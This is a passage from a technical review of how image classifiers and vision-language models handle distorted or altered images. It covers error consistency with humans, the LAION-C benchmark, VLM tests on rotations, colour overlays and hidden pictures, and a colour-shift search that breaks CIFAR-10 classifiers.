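| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The vision transformer was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student, a large CNN trained partly on labels from another model, beat them by a wide margin. The size of the training set seemed to matter most. An ordinary ResNet-50 gained nearly 12 points when its developers trained it on 940 million images, though they also changed the training method. In a regression across all 52 models, large training sets had a clear effect on accuracy, but the choice between transformers and CNNs had no significant effect by itself.

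More data did not always help, however. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did surprisingly badly, although it had the same kind of training as the successful version. Better labels don't explain CLIP's success either. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original labels.

Three versions of SimCLR, a method of learning without labels, performed unusually well on images with noise, low contrast or high-pass filtering. They had no such advantage over networks trained on labelled images with the same augmentations, so augmentation explained this apparent success too.

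Adversarial training made networks worse at most of these tests. Networks trained more strongly to withstand tiny, carefully chosen changes made more errors on ordinary distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%. A rotation leaves the object intact but moves nearly every pixel, so resistance to small pixel changes offers no protection. The same networks relied more on shape and less on texture, which is closer to how people recognise things, so relying on shape is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

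Training on larger datasets may have given the successful models features that survive distortion, or it may simply have exposed them to more distorted images. The 2021 results alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Geirhos and colleagues thought it unlikely that CLIP had trained on many eidolons or images with conflicting shape and texture, but likely that it had trained on plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

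### Accurate models with different errors

Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of all 52 models but one of the lowest scores for error consistency with people. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much less accurate but had higher error consistency with people. A model that is as accurate as people therefore does not necessarily fail on the same images.

When accuracy is high, people and classifiers both get most images right, so researchers learn little from those images about whether the two make decisions in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues, who introduced error consistency in 2020, explained that the few errors are the most informative trials.

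On the 2021 datasets of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting cues, people were more robust than most models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and one other model overlapped more with people's errors than with those of standard networks. On the other 12 datasets, which included opponent colours, rotation and noise, the best models were more accurate than people, but the errors of more accurate models did not overlap more with people's.

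Models' errors often resembled each other's more than they resembled people's, apparently because the models had learned from the same data. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have quite different architectures but were both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version with painted textures, scored only 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. The difference was smaller on silhouettes, where the first pair scored 0.71 and the second 0.67.

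These scores are less precise than they look. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) recalculated the 2021 results using bootstrapping in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They repeatedly drew a random sample of trials, with some trials appearing more than once and others not at all, and computed the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores gives a confidence interval. In simulations with 400 trials, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people's agreement with each other and their agreement with models.

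Averaging over many conditions narrows the intervals. The main result, that people's errors were more consistent with each other's than with any model's, still held. The ranking of models was less certain. CLIP came first, but no model's interval was clearly separate from those of the models next to it, so the table is not good evidence that, for example, ResNet-50 errs more like a person than the vision transformer does.

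Klein and colleagues also give error consistency a more concrete meaning. Imagine that a model copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a random share p of the images, and that its results on the rest are independent of the person's. If the two are equally accurate, then κ = p, so CLIP's 0.28 would correspond to copying 28% of the results. If their accuracies differ, the relation becomes

κ = p × 2a(1 − a) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

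where a is the person's accuracy and b the model's. For a person at 90% and a model at 60%, the fraction is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43, so copying half of the results would give a κ of only 0.21. At a = 0.5 the fraction equals 1 whatever the model's accuracy. Ideally, then, researchers would choose images that people get right about half the time. Their practical advice is looser: at least 1,000 trials per observer, and accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%.

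Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data by how difficult each condition was for people. They found that people and models sometimes failed on the same low-contrast images but gave different wrong labels. With heavy blur or noise, error consistency between people and CNNs fell almost to zero.

### New distortions for models trained on web images

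ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, was the standard test of robustness by the early 2020s. It applies several kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's held-out photographs. These distortions were largely new to classifiers trained mainly on clean ImageNet pictures.

Web-scale datasets already contain distortions like those in ImageNet-C, so a good score on it no longer shows that a model can cope with something new. Recent models also all score well, which makes them harder to tell apart. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace it for models trained on web images. They chose six distortions from a larger pool because these seemed rare on the web, were hard enough for current models and varied in difficulty for people.

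| Distortion | What it does | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Moves blocks sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 blocks | 20 blocks |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short bent lines of the local average colour | 224 columns | 60 columns |
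| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares, stars and other shapes | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches from other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells of a grid in a checkerboard pattern | By 50, out of 255 | By 150 to 255 |

The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 classes, which made 131,040 images. The classes differ somewhat from those of 2018 and include fish, fruit, snakes and musical instruments. The researchers removed photographs that showed objects from more than one class. They set the strengths so that scores would range from nearly perfect to chance for either people or a medium-sized vision transformer.

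The first check of novelty, the caption search described earlier, easily found the ImageNet-C distortions in LAION, but it doesn't show that the new LAION-C distortions are absent. People post photographic mosaics and glitch art, and a public program for making glitch art inspired the glitch effect in LAION-C, so it is safer to call these distortions rare than entirely new.

As a second check, they compared models' scores on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, using the same 16 classes for both. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off near the maximum, while those on LAION-C were lower and much more spread out. They argue that LAION-C would not be so much harder for models if its distortions were as familiar as those in ImageNet-C.

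The third check compared the images' features. The researchers took these from a CLIP model and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which treats each set of features as a bell-shaped cloud:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two clouds, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe their spread and shape, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Two identical clouds have a distance of 0. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

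This supports the claim that LAION-C is less like the web as a whole, but the distance between whole clouds of image features is a poor guide to rare images. Adding ten thousand mosaics to a dataset of hundreds of millions of images would hardly move its centre, yet a network might learn from them. The distance also reflects severity as well as novelty, since a very heavy blur could move an image's features a long way. Together, the three checks make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but they do not establish how familiar each distortion is.

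### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. The participants first practised on undistorted images and on distortions that did not appear in the test. They earned a small bonus for each block of images in which they did well.

As a control, the researchers also tested whether the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, beside that of people and of EVA02, one of the two best models. All figures are averages over the five distortion strengths.

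| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA02 | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

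EVA02 beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. The best person led by 4.4 points on mosaics and half a point on glitched images. Another version of EVA had the highest overall average, at 67.5%. ResNet-50, an older design trained here on ImageNet alone, averaged 19.9%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. Classifiers have therefore improved since 2018 on distortions that are at least uncommon in training data.

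Each participant judged five blocks of 60 images with one distortion and five with another, so only about six people judged each distortion. The study's overall score of 55.2% for the "best human observer" is an average of the top scores on each distortion, and no single person achieved it. Each top score rests on about 300 answers, so its margin of error is roughly five points either way. Neither of the best person's two leads over EVA02 is large enough to mean much.

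The fine-tuning results show that the distorted images still contain plenty of usable information. On the strongest vertical lines, for instance, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The gains are also some indirect evidence that the distortions were new to the models, because a model already trained extensively on such images should have had less to gain. The luminance checkerboard is the least convincing of the six distortions in this respect. ViT-H already scored 88.2% on it, either because it had learned from similar images or because the distortion is easy for such models. The fine-tuning results are not evidence that people can recognise the images, since the network may have learned to use traces that no person would notice.

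### Objections to the result

Using difficulty as a sign of novelty is circular if the aim is to find out how well models handle novel images. A low score might mean that an image is unfamiliar, or only that most of the object is missing. Li and colleagues can reply that difficulty was only one of three checks and that the feature distance does not depend on models' scores. Human results are more helpful because if people find two distortions equally easy but a model does much worse on one, lost information is an unlikely explanation. LAION-C and ImageNet-C were not matched for how difficult people find them, so the comparison between models' scores on them is weak evidence of novelty.

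The researchers preferred distortions that current models handled poorly, so LAION-C is not a representative sample of unfamiliar images. They might have left out a strange transformation that models handled easily. The average score on LAION-C therefore probably understates how well models classify unfamiliar images in general, which makes it more impressive that the best models matched people.

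Models may also be recognising the background instead of the object. At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, and the geometric shapes about 93%. A model could still identify a boat from a patch of open water in one corner. Li and colleagues concede that the best models very likely use such cues, and suggest that training models to fill in hidden parts of images may have made them good at it.

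Using background cues is a reasonable way to reach the right answer, and people use context too. It becomes a problem when the object appears somewhere unusual, which is when corner cases matter. Background cues probably explain much of the models' lead over people on stickers and shapes, but they don't easily explain the results on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, where the distortion affects the whole picture and the best models still roughly match people. They don't explain the luminance checkerboard result well either. A direct test would cut out the objects, place them on plain grey and reapply the distortions.

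Several of the distortions are hard for people too. The average person identified only 29.1% of the images with stickers and 34.3% of those with geometric shapes, though both scores are well above chance. A model that beats people on these images has shown an ability that people lack, but this is little evidence that it can recognise everything people can, which is what this kind of test is meant to measure.

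Li and colleagues wanted images ranging from easy to impossible, partly to leave room for future models to improve. A test of recognisable images would do better to use only the lower distortion strengths, or to select conditions using a scale of human difficulty like the one Xu and colleagues built. Of the six distortions, the glitched images are the most suitable, because people averaged 71.0% on them. EVA02 scored 78.2% and ResNet-50 20.8%, so the best new models pass a test that older ones failed badly.

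LAION-C provides less evidence on whether these models make human-like errors. It reports error consistencies of up to about 0.4 between models and people, and concludes that the two use different strategies. But only one person saw each image, so the study could not measure how much people's errors agree with each other on these images. They may not agree much, since Xu and colleagues found that people's errors overlap less as images become harder.

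Differences in accuracy also limit how high the error consistency scores can be. On the luminance checkerboard, the average person got 53.1% right and EVA02 got 93.6%. Even if EVA02 failed only on images that people also failed on, error consistency could not exceed about 0.14. Klein and colleagues point out that the study gives no confidence intervals for these scores. Klein and one of those colleagues had also worked on LAION-C. The claim that the best models see differently from people may well be right, but the 2021 data are better evidence for it.

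The models in the study all date from 2024 or earlier. The two chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored slightly above the average person, and newer models may do much better. However, anyone has been able to download LAION-C since 2025. Developers have been asked not to train on it, but a high score from a newer model would still need the same checks of its training data as a high score on ImageNet-C.

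## Tests of vision-language models on altered images

A classifier can only pick one of its classes, but a vision-language model (VLM) can be asked almost anything about a picture. Researchers have tested three abilities of VLMs on altered images, often calling them all "perception". Given a negative of a photo of a bus, a VLM names the object if it answers "bus" and names the alteration if it answers "inverted colours". It matches the picture to its original if it can tell that the negative and an ordinary photo show the same bus. Naming the object is the only one of these tasks that a classifier does, and the only one that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to do on LAION-C.

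### Passing one test and failing another

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs paired with copies rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In one test, the models named the main object, choosing from seven options such as dog, guitar and house. In another, they answered whether rotating the first picture would give the second. In half of the pairs in that test, the second picture was instead a rotated copy of a different photograph, so guessing would score 50%.

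| Model | Naming the object | Matching the rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every false pair but accepted only 0.5% of the true ones, so it was answering "no" almost regardless of the pictures. It easily recognised a giraffe on its side, so its matching score alone could wrongly suggest that rotation makes objects unrecognisable to it.

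The same model also recognises altered content better than it identifies the alteration. Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026), in *VISANALOG*, showed models a photograph before and after an edit, then a second photograph, and asked what the second would look like after the same edit. The edits were zooms, rotations, flips, hue rotations and swapped quarters of the picture, up to four at a time. With two edits, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 34.0% of the questions correctly. It got 67.9% when told what the edits were and about 68.5% when shown the second photograph already edited. Nearly all of its difficulty with the edits therefore lay in identifying them.

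The older commercial model o3 fell from 77.4% with one edit to 30.7% with four, while two people who agreed on their answers together got 100% and 90% on a sample of 40 questions. The scores with the edited picture shown are slightly inflated, because the researchers had dropped questions that neither of two other open models could answer from that picture.

### Naming objects behind colour patterns

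*Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models* (Basoc, Cosma and Radoi, March 2026) is probably the closest thing to a test of recent VLMs on unusual but recognisable transformations. A screen makes yellow by lighting red and green dots too small to see separately. Spatial colour mixing exaggerates this, breaking a picture into stripes or blocks wide enough to notice. Basoc and colleagues used eight versions, five based on red, green and blue, and three on the Ostwald system, which describes a colour as a mixture of black, white and a pure hue.

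| Overlay | What it does |
|---|---|
| SCMix-1 | Puts one stripe of the local average colour on each grey patch |
| SCMix-2 | Lays two kinds of stripe, red plus green and blue, over a grey picture |
| SCMix-3A | Lays red, green and blue stripes over a grey picture |
| SCMix-3B | Varies the length of red, green and blue stripes with the amount of each colour in the patch |
| SCMix-6 | Does the same with six colours |
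| Ostwald RGB | Replaces colours with vertical black, white and coloured lines |
| Ostwald Checker | Divides each block of a grid into black, white and a hue, in that order |
| Ostwald Random | Does the same, but alternates black and white at random |

A number called the degree sets the strength, by widening the stripes or changing the grid. The researchers tested three sizes each of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), LLaVA (1.5 at 7B and 13B, 1.6 at 34B) and Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B and 30B), where B stands for billions of adjustable values. They used four datasets:

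- 1,140 photographs of 19 kinds of animal, with all 19 names in the question
- 1,951 paintings by eight famous artists, with a question about who painted them
- 3,688 photographs of 15 landmarks, with an open question about what the picture shows
- MME, a general test with 1,188 images and 2,376 yes-or-no questions

The models were almost perfect on the undistorted animals. Accuracy fell to around 50% after the first few degrees of distortion and kept falling as the patterns grew coarser. It fell further on the other datasets. On paintings, the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL fell towards 0%, and LLaVA held up best. Some answers were unrelated to the question. One LLaVA model named "a dog" as the artist, and Qwen3-VL-30B sometimes answered questions about ordinary pictures with the title of a famous Chinese landscape painting.

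The animal test is the fairest of these. An overlay can destroy the colours and brushwork that identify a painter, in which case the model can't be expected to give the right name. The landmark scores depend on the model giving one exact name in reply to a vague question.

Basoc and colleagues also tested people on the animal pictures. Sixty-one students saw each picture for three seconds, from no more than 60 centimetres away, at degrees 2, 5 and 12. They did much better than the models, and their accuracy fell much more slowly as the distortion increased. Their answers mostly matched, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the pictures were recognisable, even to people who could not step back from the screen. However, the students were compared with the average of all nine models, including two versions of LLaVA 1.5, which dates from 2023. That average gives little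 indication of how close the best model came to people.

The patterns probably appear in training data, but rarely, like the distortions in LAION-C. The vision scientist Akiyoshi Kitaoka presented this kind of colour mixing in 2016.

Larger language models did not help much. The three sizes of Gemma 3 scored almost identically, and a model's family made more difference than its size. Shrinking each distorted animal picture from 360 pixels wide to 45 and then enlarging it again raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B by more than 30 points at degree 10. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, much as squinting does, and the average of a block of black, white and hue is close to the colour that the block replaced. The method worked on Ostwald Checker and SCMix-1, but hardly at all on the three-coloured stripes of SCMix-3A.

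Basoc and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version) a code tool that it could use to shrink the picture itself, and in one condition they required it to use the tool. Its accuracy on Ostwald Checker did not improve, whether using the tool was optional or required. They conclude that the model did not recognise that its perception was unreliable. That explains why it would ignore an optional tool, but when it had to use the tool, it may equally have failed because it chose the wrong operation.

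### Colour inversion and bent images

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 49 kinds of image alteration, including inversion. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which contains university-level problems that a model can partly solve from the text.

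| Alteration | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Average accuracy on MMBench was about 88% with normal images and about 78% with negatives. This drop is far smaller than that of the small networks tested by Hosseini and colleagues, but the two tests are hardly comparable, because the VLMs chose among a few written options and scored about 41% even with no picture.

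Having the picture added 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so there were far fewer points to lose on MMMU-Pro. This explains much of the difference between the two columns, from which Saxena and colleagues infer that perception depends on absolute colours while reasoning does not. Inversion removed about 22% of the points the picture added on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro.

The 10.1-point drop probably also overstates how often inversion hid an object. The researchers altered the images but not the questions, so a model that correctly describes the colour of a bus in the negative is marked wrong. Swapping the colour channels should affect answers to such questions about as much, but it lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Odd colours therefore don't explain roughly 7 points of the drop, and reversed lightness is the obvious candidate, as it was with the older networks. Solarising,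 a partial inversion, lowered the score by 5.6 points even at its mildest setting. It is unknown how familiar the models were with inverted images, and people did not take the test on negatives.

The largest losses came from changes to geometry. Enlarging an image by resampling it, or bending it elastically, lowered scores by up to 34 points at the strongest settings. Mild "glass blur", which shuffles pixels locally, lowered them by 8.1 points, compared with 1.6 for a severe loss of brightness. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the encoders cause these losses because they cut an image into patches, and small displacements disturb the contents of each patch. These questions were again about a single altered picture, so the losses don't measure the models' ability to match it to its original.

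Much gentler changes to an image can alter the answers of newer commercial models. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, September 2026) reported how often a slight shift in exposure changed a model's answer to multi-step physics questions. The answer changed in 9.6% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of these changes may have corrected wrong answers. But only 8.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers were wrong before the shift, so if both figures cover the same questions, at least 13.5% went from right to wrong. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives at least 2.8%.

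Exposure shifts are among the most familiar image alterations, so this does not test unseen transformations. It also does not show that the models misread the picture. Jung and colleagues found that in open models, altering an image often changed which of two nearly equally likely words the model chose, and the reasoning then took a different course. A model that only had to name an object such as a bus would make far fewer such choices.

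### Cut writing and hidden pictures

Vision-language models did much worse on some tests from 2025. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined pieces of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed the halves on top of each other, for example "hard" in red and "ware" in green. Ten people identified every item in their own script.

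Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on the idioms, with 5.2% exactly right, and GPT-5 got 5.0%. Both scores came from prompts that explained how the characters had been made. On the English words, GPT-5 had the best score, 20%. The models never read "hardware" correctly, but they read "keyboard" correctly in about 56% of attempts.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the set-up made the English task harder than necessary. The longer prompt wrongly described the halves as "diagonally fused", and both prompts told the models to answer without thinking. Separating the red letters from the green ones first would make the task easy. Reading overlapping letters also differs from recognising an object, because the reader must assign each stroke to the right letter. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both date from August 2025, so these scores do not show how well models from late 2026 would perform.

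Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, used an image generator to draw ordinary scenes whose light and dark areas also form a word or an object. For example, a city street reads "New York" when seen from a distance. The October 2025 version of their collection, HC-Bench, has 112 images, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. They asked 11 models whether anything was hidden in each picture. If a model missed the hidden text or object, they told it what was hidden and asked whether it was there.

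The models found almost nothing in the full-size images, which were between 512 and 1,440 pixels. Eight of the 11, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0% on the direct question for both kinds of image, and the highest score was 5.4%, from Grok 3 on objects. Even when the question included the answer, no model scored above 11%. Advice to zoom out or adjust the contrast did not help, nor did worked examples. When the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored between 91% and 100%.

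Some of those successes may be agreement with the hint rather than unaided recognition. A model that says "yes" to every blurry thumbnail would also do well, and asking about words that were not in the images would have revealed this. However, the same models had rejected the same hints at full size, so shrinking the images clearly had some effect. Shrinking also worked on Ostwald Checker, at a similar size. In both cases, the coarse pattern of light and dark preserves the shape, while fine detail interferes with recognition.

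Unlike a negative, a hidden picture has two right answers. A model that describes the city street has not misread the image, as it would have if it had called an inverted bus a teapot. HC-Bench measures whether a model looks for a second interpretation, so a poor score on it is weaker evidence of fragile recognition than a poor score on the striped animals.

### Naming the alteration

CLIP can only match pictures to captions, so it names an alteration by scoring the caption that describes it higher than the others. Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025), in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, tested three versions of CLIP and two of SigLIP, a similar model from Google. They altered captioned photographs from the Flickr8k dataset by rotation, blur, inversion and other standard operations, and added a description of the change, such as "this image has decreased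 sharpness", to each caption.

Three experiments tested five models. When the models had to choose which of two pictures, altered or original, better fitted the extended caption, they were right 41% to 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. When they had to choose which of two captions, extended or original, better fitted the altered picture, the CLIP models were right at least 98% of the time, while SigLIP scored 64% and 47%. When they had to choose the right description from 27, all five scored between 2.8% and 3.6%, where guessing would give 3.7%.

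The 98% result is almost certainly an artefact. A model that picks the longer caption regardless of the image would get the same result, and the other two experiments suggest that CLIP was doing something similar. Adding a false description to some captions would have shown whether it was. These models generally could not name the alterations, although CLIP is among the better models at naming objects in distorted images.

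A classifier does not need to identify how an image was altered. If it is perfectly invariant to inversion, it cannot distinguish a photograph from its negative. Anis and colleagues acknowledge this tension between invariance and identifying alterations, but argue that a large modern model should be capable of both. Software that edits images from written instructions does need to connect "rotate by 90 degrees" with its visual effect.

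Models that answer in words do better. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether 18 of them could identify both the type and the strength of a distortion. It applied 27 types at five strengths to 100 photographs, giving 13,500 four-option questions. The types did not include inversion. In the April 2026 results, the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, against 25% for guessing.

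GPT-5.4 got 38.4% at the mildest strength and 72.9% at the strongest. Model size did not reliably predict performance, since the 4B version of Qwen3.5 beat the 9B version. In four of five comparisons, a model did worse when it reasoned at length before answering.

Goyal and colleagues give 65.7% as the human score and describe the best model as just below it. That score is based on the majority vote of three experienced annotators and excludes 23 of the 256 images, on which they reached no majority. Counting those images as misses lowers the score to 59.8%, and the average annotator scored 60.2%. The best model was therefore about level with people on this task. Much of the difficulty lies in judging the strength of an alteration, which the annotators identified correctly 70% of the time, compared with 84% for its type.

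The multiple-choice format also has a flaw. One wrong option always repeats the correct type of transformation with a different strength, and another repeats the correct strength with a different type. In the printed example, only the right answer overlaps with two other options, so a test-taker could find it without looking at the image. The models evidently made little use of this pattern, or they would have scored far higher, but a future model might use it more.

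### Matching an altered picture to its original

A model can guess that two photographs match without comparing shapes, for example because both show a brown dog on a lawn. Qiu and colleagues therefore repeated their rotation test with 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them probably rare in the models' training data. The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.5% on photographs to 75.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 92.7% to 76.9%. The four Qwen models scored between 51% and 57%.

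Rotation was the hardest change for the models. Most models answered correctly at least 96% of the time when shown two identical characters or two different ones. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rejected 37% of the identical pairs. When one character was a shrunken copy of the other, all six models scored above 95% on English letters but only 74% to 83% on the unfamiliar scripts. Shrinking the characters to a tenth of their original size may have erased some of the strokes.

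Most errors on rotation were rejections of true matches, which could reflect caution about an oddly worded question as much as difficulty with geometry. When the researchers first gave two worked examples, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of true matches on Malayalam characters, up from 34%, and still rejected 91% of false ones, down from 94%. This is a real improvement, though it was measured on only 47 characters. Qwen3-VL-30B mostly went from rejecting too many pairs to accepting too many. After seeing a character at four angles, it accepted 87% of true matches but also 77% of false ones.

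*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could match faces despite changes in appearance. The models saw a celebrity's face and had to pick the same person from four pictures. The correct picture was the original photograph, a version with a pixel-level change such as blur or noise, or a version that an image generator had redrawn in another style with the same layout. The table gives some of the results from December 2025.

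| Model | Original | Pixel changes | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2% | 80.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.5% | 65.1% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.8% | 30.1% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.2% | 84.4% | 43.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 27.7% | 40.7% | 26.7% |
| People (two annotators) | 100% | 100% | 89.1% |

Blur and noise did not reduce accuracy, but stylising reduced it sharply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was systematically picking wrong answers. The test with printed words had similar results. Accuracy fell from 96% to 32% for Gemma 3 27B and from 100% to 84% for people.

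In the first column, the right answer was the same photograph the model had just seen, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B found it only half the time. When the researchers arranged four pictures in a single grid and asked where the face was, the same model scored 98%. It could evidently tell the faces apart but had trouble handling several separate images. A low score on an altered version may therefore be due as much to the format as to the alteration.

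### Where the information gets lost

In a VLM that answers questions, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, and a small network passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. When the answer is wrong, either the encoder failed to capture the necessary information or the language model failed to use it. The distinction matters in practice because developers often reuse one encoder across a family of models and enlarge only the language model.

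Qiu and colleagues conclude that, at least in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the encoder seems to keep the information about rotated characters, which is then lost in the language model. They compared the encoder's output for each character with its output for the rotated copy, and the two stayed fairly similar even at large angles. The complete model, however, accepted only 2% of those rotated pairs.

The conclusion may be right, but similarity alone can't establish it. Handwritten characters are all black strokes on white, so an encoder might produce vectors that are as similar for two different characters as for two copies of the same one. Those vectors would then be no use for telling true matches from false ones. The researchers also averaged the vectors of all the patches, which obscures how the strokes are arranged. Basoc and colleagues give a reason to distrust such averages. In the CLIP and SigLIP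 encoders, the similarity between a picture and its striped version often stayed high as the stripes grew coarser, even though VLMs built on encoders of this kind failed to name the animal.

Most of the evidence suggests that the encoder caused the failures on striped animals. All sizes of Gemma 3 share one encoder, which its developers left unchanged while training the rest of the model, and all sizes failed almost equally. If the encoder's output had clearly represented an elephant, one would expect the 27B model to recognise it more often than the 4B model. Shrinking the picture changes only what the encoder receives, and it recovered much of the lost accuracy.

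Face matching shows the opposite pattern. With the same encoder, Gemma 3's score on unaltered faces rose from 25% to 78% as the language model grew from 4B to 27B, so the smaller model must have been failing to use information in the encoder's output. Available information may also go unused in naming alterations. Ramos and colleagues could identify compression and sharpening from the output of CLIP-type encoders with a simple classifier, whereas the captions in the Flickr8k experiments did no better than chance. However, the alterations were different, and a trained classifier has an advantage over a caption.

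Researchers could settle the question for negatives by training a similar classifier to name objects from the encoder's patch vectors, using only ordinary photographs, and then testing it on negatives. They would repeat this with vectors from the connecting network's output and from inside the language model. If accuracy on negatives were already poor at the encoder, a larger language model would be unlikely to help. If accuracy were good at the encoder but poor at later stages, the language model would need training to use the information it already receives.

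## Searching for transformations that break a classifier

There is only one negative of each photograph, but a hue shift can rotate the colours by any angle. A tester can try many angles on the same picture and keep one that the classifier gets wrong. This turns a fixed test into a search and changes what the score measures. For a set T of transformations, a classifier F and the label y that people give to image x,

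average accuracy = mean over x of the share of t in T for which F(t(x)) = y

worst-case accuracy = share of x for which F(t(x)) = y for every t in T

Suppose a tester applies ten hue shifts to each of ten pictures, and the classifier gets one version of each picture wrong. Its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. The average is the better guide if the shifts occur at random in use, while the worst case matters if an opponent can choose the shift or if even a rare error is unacceptable. Adding transformations to T can lower the worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the tester also states what T contains.

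### The colour-shift search

Hosseini and Poovendran ran a search of this kind in 2018 on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, their program did the following:

1. Convert the picture to hue, saturation and value, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. On try number i, counting from 0, draw a hue shift at random between 0 and 1, and a saturation shift at random between −i/1000 and i/1000.
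3. Add the hue shift to every pixel, wrapping round from 1 to 0. Add the saturation shift to every pixel, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. Leave value unchanged.
4. Classify the result. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise try again, up to 1,000 times.

Every pixel gets the same shift because separate shifts would cover the picture in coloured noise. Large changes in saturation make a picture grey or garish, so the saturation range starts at zero and widens slowly. The search therefore tends to succeed with a small change if one is enough.

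| Network | Ordinary images | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a standard CNN | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network hardened against small pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted copies as well | 89.9% | 69.1% |

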